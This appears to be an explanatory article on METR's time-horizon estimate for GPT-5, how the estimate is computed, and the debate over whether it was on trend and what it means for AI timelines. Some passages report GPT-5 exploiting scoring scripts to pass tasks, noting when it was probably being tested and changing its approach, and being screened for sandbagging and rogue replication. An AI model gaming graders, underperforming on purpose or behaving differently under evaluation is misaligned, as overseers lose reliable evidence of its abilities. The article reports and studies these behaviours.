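# GPT-5's METR time horizon and the dispute over whether it was on trend

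## What METR measured and what it found for GPT-5

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks to society. Since March 2025 it has summarized the ability of many of the models it tests with one figure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which METR statistically estimates that the model will succeed half the time. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour has a roughly even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled programmer an hour.

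OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and METR put its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Some commentators took the figure as confirming that AI abilities were still growing exponentially, while critics saw a plateau in the same figure. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, agreed that progress was on or somewhat above trend but moved his forecast for the full automation of AI research further into the future.

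### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and applied it to 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, which contains mainly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven were machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, which all count as eight hours long. The team wrote the other 66, single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, because models from before 2023 fail at almost anything longer. For example, picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes. Writing custom code for a graphics processor to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

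The task lengths come mostly from timing contractors whom METR paid to do the tasks. They were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks without a usable human time, researchers estimated the length.

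Each AI model then makes about eight attempts at every task. It works through a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and see the results. A script scores each attempt, and METR converts the score to pass or fail. On tasks with a graded score, an attempt passes if it reaches human performance.

The last step is to put a curve through the results. Success falls off fairly steadily against the logarithm of human time, a scale on which going from one minute to two counts for as much as going from four hours to eight. Kwa and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic curve, an S-shape that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

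p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the length of the task in human time. METR fits the other two numbers, h and β, separately for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. A task from a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so that a batch of near-identical crossword puzzles cannot dominate the fit. The fitted curve also gives the task length for any other success rate, and METR usually reports the 80% time horizon as well, which is much shorter.

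A two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they would take a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer on a first day. It doesn't measure how long the model works, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The measure applies to self-contained tasks that a script can score, which excludes much real work. Combining easy tasks doesn't produce a longer one by this measure, so METR treats a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

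### The seven-month and four-month trends

Kwa and colleagues plotted each leading model's time horizon against its release date. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and by early 2025 the best models had reached around an hour or more. On a logarithmic scale, the points between lay close to a straight line, which indicates exponential growth. The slope gave a doubling time of about seven months (207 days in the revised version of the paper, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240).

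Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis, that METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons themselves. The straight line METR found is therefore a pattern in the data, not a result of the curve-fitting.

A second line, fitted only to models from 2024 and 2025, was steeper, and METR later described it as a doubling time of four months. At that rate the time horizon grows by a factor of eight in a year, compared with about 3.3 at the first line's doubling time of seven months. In its March 2025 announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR calculated that the steeper trend would bring forward the arrival of AI that can do month-long tasks by about two and a half years.

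Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in the steeper line because it was based on only seven frontier models. One possible explanation they gave for the faster growth was that developers had begun training models to act over many steps by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. This training might keep growth fast for years, or it might give a one-time gain because developers made the easiest improvements first.

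### The result for GPT-5

METR tested the version that OpenAI calls gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, gives the model's 50% time horizon as around 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. METR's own figure, before rounding, is 2 hours 17 minutes. The system card gives 1 hour 30 minutes for o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, and describes the new estimate as consistent with the long-term trend. GPT-5's 80% time horizon was about 26 minutes, according to METR's report on its successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

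These two horizons determine the whole curve. At the 80% horizon of 26 minutes, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so (137/26)^β = 4 and β is about 0.83. The odds on a task of t minutes are therefore (137/t)^0.83. The predicted success rate is roughly 67% for a one-hour task (odds of 2 to 1) and 26% for an eight-hour task (odds of about 0.35 to 1). Each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds by about 44%.

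The curve slopes gently. According to it, GPT-5 would complete a quarter of the tasks that take a working day and fail a third of those that take an hour. The formula shouldn't be taken literally at success rates as high as 99%, where it gives a time horizon of about half a minute. In a 2026 essay for METR on the measure's limitations, Thomas Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would need around 300 highly diverse tasks for every band of task length, with almost no scoring errors.

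GPT-5's success rate also varies widely among tasks where its predicted success rate is one half. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each of these tasks, eight attempts would all succeed or all fail on fewer than one task in a hundred. So most of the uncertainty about whether GPT-5 can do a given two-hour task comes from differences between tasks rather than chance variation between attempts, and trying again often does not help.

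### How firm the number is

The upper end of the interval, 4 hours 30 minutes, is about four times the lower end, 65 minutes. That is two doublings, or about 14 months of progress on the seven-month trend. METR calculates such intervals by bootstrapping, which means randomly resampling the task families, the tasks within them and the attempts thousands of times, and refitting the curve each time. Much of the width therefore reflects which tasks happen to be in the suite. METR put a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes, but Kwa wrote that the true value might be 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

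Comparisons between models are more reliable than this, because the errors are correlated. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for AI, and a suite that happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI will raise every model's measured time horizon. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of the trend more than any single point on it. In a later essay, Kwa was more cautious, describing the error bars on comparisons as only "a bit smaller". Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. GPT-5's time horizon was about 50% longer than o3's, which is a much larger gap but still too uncertain to quote to two digits.

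Some tasks in the suite were faulty because their instructions were ambiguous or they assumed tools that the AI did not have. In November 2025 METR recalculated the horizons without seven such tasks. GPT-5's figure rose by about 28%, which would take it from 2 hours 17 minutes to nearly 3 hours. The figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose by the same proportion, as one would expect from correlated errors. METR warned that the procedure is lopsided because reviewers looked for faults only among failed runs.

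Another concern was that the suite had too few tasks hard enough for GPT-5, which would make it understate the model's abilities. But METR identified at least seven tasks, separate from the seven faulty ones, that GPT-5 never solved and where METR was confident that the failures were real. In November, METR also scored a hypothetical agent that matched the best real model's performance on each task. Its 50% time horizon was about 10 hours. Choosing the best model for each task after seeing the results inflates that figure, but it still suggests that the suite could measure time horizons longer than GPT-5's.

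Cheating has the opposite effect. Models sometimes get a passing score by exploiting the scoring script, and METR found many cases when it reviewed GPT-5's reasoning, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR marks unambiguous cases as failures. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting 14 such runs as failures was enough to lower the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

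The largest revision came from new tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. GPT-5's estimate rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, which is still within the original interval. The new interval is 117 to 480 minutes. o3's estimate rose only 29%, to 121 minutes, so GPT-5's lead over it grew from roughly 50% to roughly 75%. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The correlation between models' errors evidently makes comparisons more reliable only up to a point, and helps least when the models are far apart in ability.

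Two months later, METR found that its fitting software had mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow (METR, 2026). The correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons. METR also examined the noise in the human times, which is considerable. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, which include GPT-5, this noise made no substantial difference to the 50% horizon. It did bias 80% horizons downward.

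GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes is less certain than its 50% horizon. It is not a separate measurement, since a single two-parameter curve has to fit the easy and hard tasks together, and a few stray failures on trivial tasks are enough to flatten that curve. METR also assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability in that range can change a model's horizon a lot. Another reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten, because the method does not model how much difficulty varies from task to task. Correcting for this would lower the figure sharply, whereas METR's own corrections raise it. It seems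 safest to conclude from the 80% horizon only that GPT-5 was reliable on much shorter tasks than the headline number suggests.

### Why METR ran the test

METR wanted to know whether GPT-5, or models soon to follow it, could cause a catastrophe by acting outside human control. It spent three weeks before the release on the evaluation, in partnership with OpenAI, and it accepts no payment for such work, as METR's *Evaluation reports* notes. The time horizon was one of several pieces of evidence.

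OpenAI's system card summarizes METR's conclusions, which METR called tentative. GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. It was unlikely to be able to mislead researchers about its abilities in any significant, strategic way, or to sabotage AI development. It was also unlikely to be capable of "rogue replication", which means acquiring the money and computers to keep itself running while evading attempts to shut it down. METR thought these conclusions would still hold after a further improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

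A time horizon bears fairly directly on the first of these, as METR explained in its November report. For researchers to work ten times faster, their own share of the work has to shrink to a tenth of what it was. Checking and correcting AI-written code probably takes more than a tenth of the time that writing it would have taken, at least in some areas. So a tenfold speedup needs AI that can do nearly all the engineering with very little supervision, and a model that fails a third of one-hour tasks is far from able to do that.

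The argument assumes that GPT-5 did not sandbag, that is, underperform on purpose to look harmless. METR used another OpenAI model, o4-mini, to screen 789 runs for signs of sandbagging and found no clear evidence. Reading the reasoning by hand was less reassuring, because GPT-5 sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested, changed its approach according to the kind of test, and in one run correctly named METR and the task.

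METR relied on OpenAI's own statements for the rest. In response to a checklist from METR, OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, that no training had directly pushed the model to hide its reasoning, and that it knew of no internal tools or techniques that would drastically improve performance. METR said these answers gave it much more confidence than it had in earlier pre-release evaluations. When it used a similar checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR stated that it had not independently verified the answers and was assuming they were true.

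METR also noted that the timing of its evaluation was a limitation. The dangers it was looking for could arise before any public release, through internal use or theft of the model. If the evaluation had found a serious risk, the best time to act on it would already have passed by the time METR got access.

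## The case that GPT-5 confirmed the exponential trend

Within a day of GPT-5's launch, several prominent people in AI called it a sign that progress was slowing. François Fleuret, a researcher at Meta, said "We are seeing the plateau: just scaling up is coming to an end." Scaling up here means making models larger and training them on more data, which takes more computing power, or compute. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, spoke of "diminishing returns". *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, quotes both remarks and disputes them.

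### What the critics meant by a plateau

Marcus did not think that progress had stopped. In his *GPT-5 hot take*, written as the model came out, he acknowledged "good progress on many fronts" but placed GPT-5 among its competitors rather than ahead of them. xAI's Grok 4 had beaten it on ARC-AGI-2, a test of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. A few days later, in *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, he granted that the model might be "a moderate quantitative improvement" and cheaper to use. But he said it failed in the same ways as its predecessors. It lost track of the rules of chess, got the parts of objects wrong in pictures and sometimes miscounted.

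Marcus attributes these failures to distribution shift, meaning that neural networks do badly on problems unlike those in their training data. In his view, a field has hit a wall when it makes real progress in some respects but stays stuck in others.

The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that the leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4 came from pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. After GPT-4, larger pretraining runs brought smaller gains, so companies turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of tasks. Newport thinks post-training raises scores on specific benchmarks without making models much more useful in general.

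A rising time horizon is compatible with nearly all of this. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a script can score, as METR's are. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thought GPT-5 was on trend, also warned in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* that benchmarks overrepresent the tasks where models are improving fastest. When METR gave an AI agent a small set of real software tasks that summer, the agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review. So the time horizon can count against the conclusion many people drew from the launch, that AI had stopped getting better at long software tasks, but it has little bearing on whether models generalize in the way Marcus thinks they must.

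### The launch and the name

Transformer had also called GPT-5 a "surprisingly incremental release" at first. The following week, its article *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* argued that the model "perfectly fits" the exponential on METR's graph and that OpenAI had caused the disappointment itself. The router, which decides which version of GPT-5 answers a question, was broken. Usage limits were tight, and users disliked the new personality. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things".

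GPT-5's router affected which model people were judging. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that many critics were evaluating the quick default when they should have been evaluating GPT-5-Thinking, the version METR had tested. Some of the gap between METR's results and public opinion therefore came from people judging a different model.

The name raised expectations too, since each earlier whole number had marked a large jump. According to Transformer, OpenAI could have avoided much of the confusion by naming o3 GPT-5. In Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, the journalist Garrison Lovely added that people had compared GPT-4 with technology that was years old, but GPT-5 with rival models released in the previous few months.

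GPT-5 is hard to compare directly with GPT-4 because the older tests leave little room for higher scores. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scores rose from 44% for GPT-3 to 86% for GPT-4, so no later model could repeat that gain. On SWE-bench Verified, a harder test of practical programming, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of problems and GPT-5 solved 65%. Time horizons have no such ceiling, at least until the tasks become too easy for a model, and Lovely used them for the comparison. METR's estimates were nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, so they grew by a factor of about 33 and then about 27.

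The time horizon doubled every 6.7 months over the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and every 6.1 months over the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Lovely therefore didn't need to concede that the two jumps suggest "a relative slowdown".

In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Mowshowitz also responds to Marcus's examples of failure. He argues that critics constructed many of them to trip the model up, for instance by altering a familiar riddle so that the usual answer is wrong, and that finding a question GPT-5 gets wrong does not show that it can't do that kind of task. This is fair as a description of ordinary use. But an altered riddle resembles the training data and differs in the part that matters, so the reply does not refute Marcus's argument about distribution shift.

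The argument was of some political importance. Two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and another White House official, Sriram Krishnan, later called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI) "effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz doubted that GPT-5 had changed any policy, because Sacks had been making similar arguments for months.

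### Whether GPT-5 was scaled up

GPT-5's modest gains probably aren't evidence that scaling no longer works, because the model doesn't seem to have been far larger than GPT-4. Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5 at OpenAI, said that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the model before, and that GPT-5 had not. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than that of GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI had released earlier in the year.

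Epoch's explanation is that post-training had begun to improve performance more per dollar than pretraining. Around September 2024, researchers developed new ways of training models to reason before they answer. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods achieve the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training do as well as $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old kind. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but experiments on large models are slow, good post-training data takes time to collect, and OpenAI faced pressure from competitors. Epoch's estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute was probably rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

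Marcus was unconvinced. He insisted, in an exchange that Zvi reproduces, that GPT-5 was surely scaled up relative to GPT-4 and that OpenAI had implied as much. He added that if OpenAI had decided not to scale, that was even more reason to think scaling had reached diminishing returns.

The last point has some force, though GPT-4.5 is better evidence for it than GPT-5. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at a model good enough to be called GPT-5. Josh You, an Epoch data analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, Claude 3.6 Sonnet. That looks like a disappointment for pretraining, but it shows only that post-training gave better returns at the time, not that pretraining had stopped improving models. Epoch expected OpenAI to go back to larger training runs, because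 post-training compute couldn't keep growing so fast for much more than another year.

METR plots time horizons against release dates rather than compute, so its trend can continue even when the source of improvement changes. This seems to have happened with GPT-5. Time horizons kept growing without the usual hundredfold increase in pretraining, which counts against the view that their growth depended on it. GPT-5's result could not establish whether post-training can sustain the trend for years.

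### Four meanings of "on trend"

People who agreed that GPT-5 was on trend often compared it with different things. In the system card, OpenAI compared it with the seven-month trend. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend", and METR reported that month that autonomous capabilities might recently have advanced faster than the long-term trend. Transformer meant roughly that the new point fell on the curve.

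Others compared GPT-5 with their own forecasts. Wildeford had predicted a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from about 1 hour 24 minutes to 4 hours 24 minutes, and regarded GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes as a good match. A few weeks before the release, Greenblatt (2025), in *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025 and 2026?*, had extended the four-month trend from o3 to get 3 hours, then lowered the forecast to 2 hours 45 minutes because early reports were lukewarm. GPT-5's result was a little below that forecast, but Greenblatt had also warned that two-hour and three-hour horizons are hard to tell apart.

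The choice of starting model makes a large difference. If the time horizon grows from h₁ to h₂ in d days, the implied doubling time is

T = d / log₂(h₂/h₁)

The table applies this formula to three earlier models, using estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). *Time Horizon 1.1* lists results on both the original task suite and the enlarged one. GPT-5's estimated time horizon is 138 minutes on the original suite and 214 minutes on the enlarged one.

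| Starting model | Days before GPT-5 | Horizon, original suite | Doubling time, original suite | Horizon, enlarged suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 877 | 5.4 min | 188 days | 3.5 min | 148 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 164 | 56 min | 126 days | 60 min | 89 days |
| o3 (April 2025) | 113 | 94 min | 204 days | 121 min | 137 days |

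On the figures available in August 2025, the doubling time from o3 to GPT-5 was 204 days, which would put GPT-5 on the seven-month trend. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released only 51 days before o3, the doubling time was 126 days, which would put GPT-5 on the four-month trend. The results differ because o3 was a large improvement on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though Greenblatt suspected it was a one-time bump. Measured from GPT-4, the doubling time was 188 days, slightly less than seven months.

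Doubling times calculated over even shorter gaps between releases are implausibly short. Grok 4 had a time horizon of 109 minutes and came out 29 days before GPT-5, which implies a doubling time of 85 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, at 114 minutes, two days before GPT-5, which implies a doubling time of about a week.

Every doubling time in the table is shorter with the enlarged suite, and the one measured from o3 drops from 204 days to 137. Nobody could have known this in August 2025, but it suggests that the apparent match between GPT-5 and the seven-month trend was partly due to the tasks in the original suite.

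### What one estimate could confirm

Extending the seven-month trend from o3 predicts a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, almost exactly what METR found. The four-month trend predicts 3 hours. Extending the same two trends from Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicts 1 hour 36 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes, respectively. All four predictions fall inside GPT-5's 95% interval of 1 hour 5 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes.

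A rough calculation shows that the GPT-5 result is only weak evidence for either trend. Suppose that GPT-5's interval describes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and that the starting model's time horizon is known exactly. Measured from o3, the GPT-5 result is then about 1.3 times as likely on the seven-month trend as on the four-month trend, which would move someone who began undecided to 57% for the slower trend. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it is about 1.6 times as likely on the four-month trend, which would move them to 62% for the faster one. Correlated errors should make the real comparison somewhat more decisive, but the starting models' own wide intervals make it less so.

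The two trends' predictions also take time to diverge. With doubling times of 210 and 120 days, they differ by a factor of two only after 280 days, and GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3.

The result was more informative about the extremes. Before the release, Greenblatt had said that a time horizon above six hours would indicate a jump far above trend, and GPT-5's whole interval is below that. Wildeford also took GPT-5 as strong evidence that scaling up reinforcement learning would not bring extremely fast progress in 2025. At the other extreme, even the bottom of the interval is about 12 times GPT-4's time horizon, so software ability had clearly not been flat since 2023. A stall that began after o3 is harder to exclude, because o3's 94 minutes also lies within GPT-5's interval. The errors in the two models' estimates are correlated, so GPT-5 was probably better than o3 despite this overlap,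 but a slowdown that began in the summer of 2025 would not yet have been visible.

An on-trend result also cannot rule out a later plateau, because growth that eventually levels off follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential early on. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve to its data because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small differences in the early data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

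The two trends lead to very different forecasts. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, two more years of growth would give a time horizon of about 25 hours (three working days) on the seven-month trend, or about 155 hours (roughly a month of full-time work) on the four-month trend.

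## Why Greenblatt lengthened his timelines after an on-trend result

Greenblatt had forecast a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 45 minutes for GPT-5, close to the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR found. Yet on August 20, 2025, thirteen days after the release, he lowered from 25% to 15% his probability that AI would be able to do all the work of AI research and development (R&D) by the start of 2029.

Greenblatt's forecast, based on o3 and the four-month trend, was the middle of a wide range. He also thought it plausible, though unlikely, that GPT-5 would exceed six hours, two doublings above o3. Much of his probability for early automation depended on surprises like that.

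### Why he had thought a jump plausible

Greenblatt had several reasons to expect unusually fast progress in 2025. AI companies were still using little compute for reinforcement learning (RL), so they could increase it quickly. OpenAI seemed to have focused on problems a model answers in one turn, and might not yet have tried hard to train models on multi-step software tasks. And the disappointing large pretraining runs might have gone wrong for more or less accidental reasons, which later runs would avoid.

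In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025), Greenblatt guessed that o3's RL had used about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining, and that companies already had the hardware for roughly 30 times more. They lacked environments, the scored tasks on which a model practices. Talking to 80,000 Hours when the best models had a time horizon of about an hour and a half, he predicted that it would double every two to four months over the following year. At that rate, it would have reached between 12 and 96 hours by the end of the year-long period.

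Greenblatt wrote afterwards that a year of fast progress might have brought a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, along with near-maximum scores on SWE-bench Verified and 75% to 80% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. The time horizon would have had to double every 48 days to get from o3's 94 minutes to eight hours in the 113 days before GPT-5. GPT-5 fell 1.8 doublings short, and eight hours is well above the top of METR's interval for it (4 hours 30 minutes). METR's measurement was too imprecise to distinguish the seven-month trend from the four-month trend, but it was still good evidence against the fast scenario, which mattered most to Greenblatt's short timelines.

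He had begun to doubt that scenario before GPT-5's release because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 were somewhat worse than it implied. He had also learned that o3's training focused more on software engineering than he had thought, so OpenAI had already tried some of what he expected to produce a jump. In July he worried that he was relying on old beliefs and should already have lowered his probability of short timelines further. When a reader of Redwood Research (2025) asked whether he was overreacting to a single model, Greenblatt answered that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5". The release had only prompted him to write up what he had learned over the year.

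### The August forecast

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025), Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Progress in 2025 was therefore about 50% faster than the historical rate.

He was wary of this speed-up because a one-time bump at o3, followed by a return to the ordinary pace, would also fit the data. The figure also depends on dating models by public release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, so dating it by announcement would move much of the speed-up into 2024. For the next two years he expected a doubling time of around 170 days, slower than in 2025 but faster than the seven-month trend.

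His probability of full automation by the start of 2033 fell from 50% to 45%, a much smaller drop than for 2029. He now thought timelines of under three years were about half as likely as before. (In 2026 he raised the 2029 figure to a bit below 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.) A few weeks after the August post, he said his median had moved about two years later, from January 2032 to January 2034. But he had partly reconstructed the earlier date, and the August post implies a delay closer to one year.

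### From 26 minutes to a month

Greenblatt's main calculation extrapolates the 80% time horizon until it reaches one month. He gave only the result, but the steps are easy to reconstruct. GPT-5's 80% time horizon was about 26 minutes, and METR counts a month of work as 167 hours. The number of doublings between them is

log₂(167 × 60 / 26) ≈ 8.6

At 170 days each, 8.6 doublings take about 1,460 days, or four years, which gives a date of August 2029. The 50% time horizon would reach the same length after 6.2 doublings, or just under three years, so requiring 80% reliability adds about 13 months.

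The starting point is the weakest part of this calculation. One reanalysis argues that METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long. If so, reaching the same endpoint would take another 3.3 doublings, or about a year and a half. Greenblatt was also not very confident in extrapolating over four years. He expected compute growth to slow toward the end of the period, but thought the time horizon might by then be growing superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

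The meaning of a one-month time horizon is also unclear. Greenblatt doubted that METR's tasks could measure time horizons much beyond eight hours, so he asked readers to imagine a suite of similar but longer and harder tasks. Kwa has pointed out that all of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human work that takes months involves other people.

Greenblatt did not treat reliable month-long tasks as full automation. He thought AI R&D might start to speed up substantially at around that point, but he expected two further delays:

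- Getting from 80% reliability on month-long benchmark tasks to the full automation of research engineering would take a median of perhaps two years, and more likely than not over one year. This estimate already allows for AI speeding up the research.
- Getting from there to the full automation of AI R&D would take somewhere between three months and a year and a half.

Adding these to the four years gives a date between late 2031 and early 2033. His stated median is a little later, which is reasonable because a sum of central estimates leaves out the chance that progress slows or stops.

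The same reasoning explains the drop to 15% for 2029. Greenblatt gave only about a 25% chance that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. He calculated that this would require an average doubling time of 96 days (starting from 26 minutes gives about 100). Even if AI reached that point, he thought it was unlikely to reach full automation within another year. If "unlikely" means less than a 50% chance, this path accounts for at most 12 or 13 percentage points, so some of his 15% must come from other paths, such as a breakthrough during 2028. These probabilities are rough guesses and fit together only loosely.

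### How a result on trend can be bad news for short timelines

A timeline forecast is an average over several possible futures, and evidence for the middle one makes those on either side less likely. Whether the average moves earlier or later depends on how likely each future seemed beforehand.

Two imaginary forecasters, Ana and Karl, are predicting AI progress at the start of 2025. Ana thinks a jump is quite plausible, and Karl expects a stall. They agree on how likely each future is to produce an on-trend 2025 and to lead to full automation of AI R&D by a given date. The numbers are illustrative, and Ana's are chosen to come out close to Greenblatt's.

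| Future | Chance of an on-trend 2025 | Full automation by 2029 | Full automation by 2033 | Ana before | Ana after | Karl before | Karl after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 10% | 60% | 80% | 30% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| Steady growth | 60% | 12% | 45% | 55% | 88% | 25% | 67% |
| Stall | 10% | 2% | 10% | 15% | 4% | 70% | 31% |

To update, each forecaster multiplies their weight on each future by the chance that it would produce an on-trend year, then rescales the products to add up to 100%. Ana's products are 0.03, 0.33 and 0.015, which sum to 0.375, so her weight on a jump falls to 0.03/0.375, or 8%.

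Her probability of full automation by the start of 2029 falls from 25% to 15%, while Karl's rises from 7% to 10%. They saw the same evidence and interpreted it the same way, and their estimates ended up closer together.

The example also shows why Greenblatt's figure for 2033 barely moved. Automation by 2029 mostly requires a jump, so its probability falls sharply without one. By 2033 steady growth has a good chance of being enough, and Ana now thinks steady growth is more likely because she has largely ruled out a stall. Her probability for 2033 falls only from 50% to 46%, while Karl's rises from 22% to 35%.

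Greenblatt himself counted on-trend progress as evidence that fairly fast growth would continue, and against the idea that AI had reached the top of an S-shaped curve soon after GPT-4. He saw a reasonable case for raising his probability for 2033, but decided the absence of unusually fast progress outweighed it.

### The disagreement with Kokotajlo

Greenblatt compared his views with those of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Kokotajlo had also lengthened his timelines. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) quotes him as saying that his median had slipped from 2028 to 2029 because of better forecasting models and slightly slower progress than he had expected. He said that he "directionally" agreed with Greenblatt, according to the AI Futures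 Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), but he put his median for AGI at around the end of 2029. That is about four years before Greenblatt's median for full automation of AI R&D, although the two milestones are not identical.

Part of the difference is about superexponential growth. Kokotajlo argues that as tasks get longer, extending them further requires fewer new skills. Going from one-day to ten-day projects, for instance, requires fewer than going from six-minute to one-hour tasks. If AI acquires the missing skills at a steady rate, each doubling of the time horizon should take less time than the last, and he has suggested 10% less as an example.

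Slightly shortening each successive doubling makes a large difference. If the first doubling takes 170 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 8.6 doublings to a one-month horizon take 2.8 years, compared with four years at a constant 170 days each. Infinitely many doublings would fit within 1,700 days of the start, which is less than five years.

In a stronger version, superexponential growth halves the average doubling time, to 85 days, in the period before the 80% horizon reaches one month. That would bring month-long tasks forward to August 2027, and would require each doubling to take roughly 20% less time than the one before. Greenblatt thought this 10% to 15% likely and Kokotajlo about 35%.

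Greenblatt accepted that superexponential growth would probably make a big difference eventually. He doubted that it would come so early, because a plain exponential still fitted the data well after many doublings. He also thought that the skills people use for tasks lasting a few months are enough for tasks lasting several years, but that the skills they use for tasks lasting a day or a week are not enough for tasks lasting several months. By that reasoning, the acceleration should begin at tasks of a few months for people, and he expected it to begin at even longer tasks for AI.

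Neither of them had much data. According to Kwa, the AI Futures Project's model can put the first AI able to automate coding anywhere from 2028 to 2050, depending on how superexponential the growth is. GPT-5's result couldn't show how superexponential it is. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a 170-day doubling is followed by one of 153 days, and that 17-day difference is far too small to detect given METR's wide error bars.

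Greenblatt and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how long it would take AI to go from doing month-long tasks to fully automating research engineering. Greenblatt's median was two years, much longer than Kokotajlo's estimate. They would disagree about this even if they had the same forecast for METR's graph.

### Objections to the update

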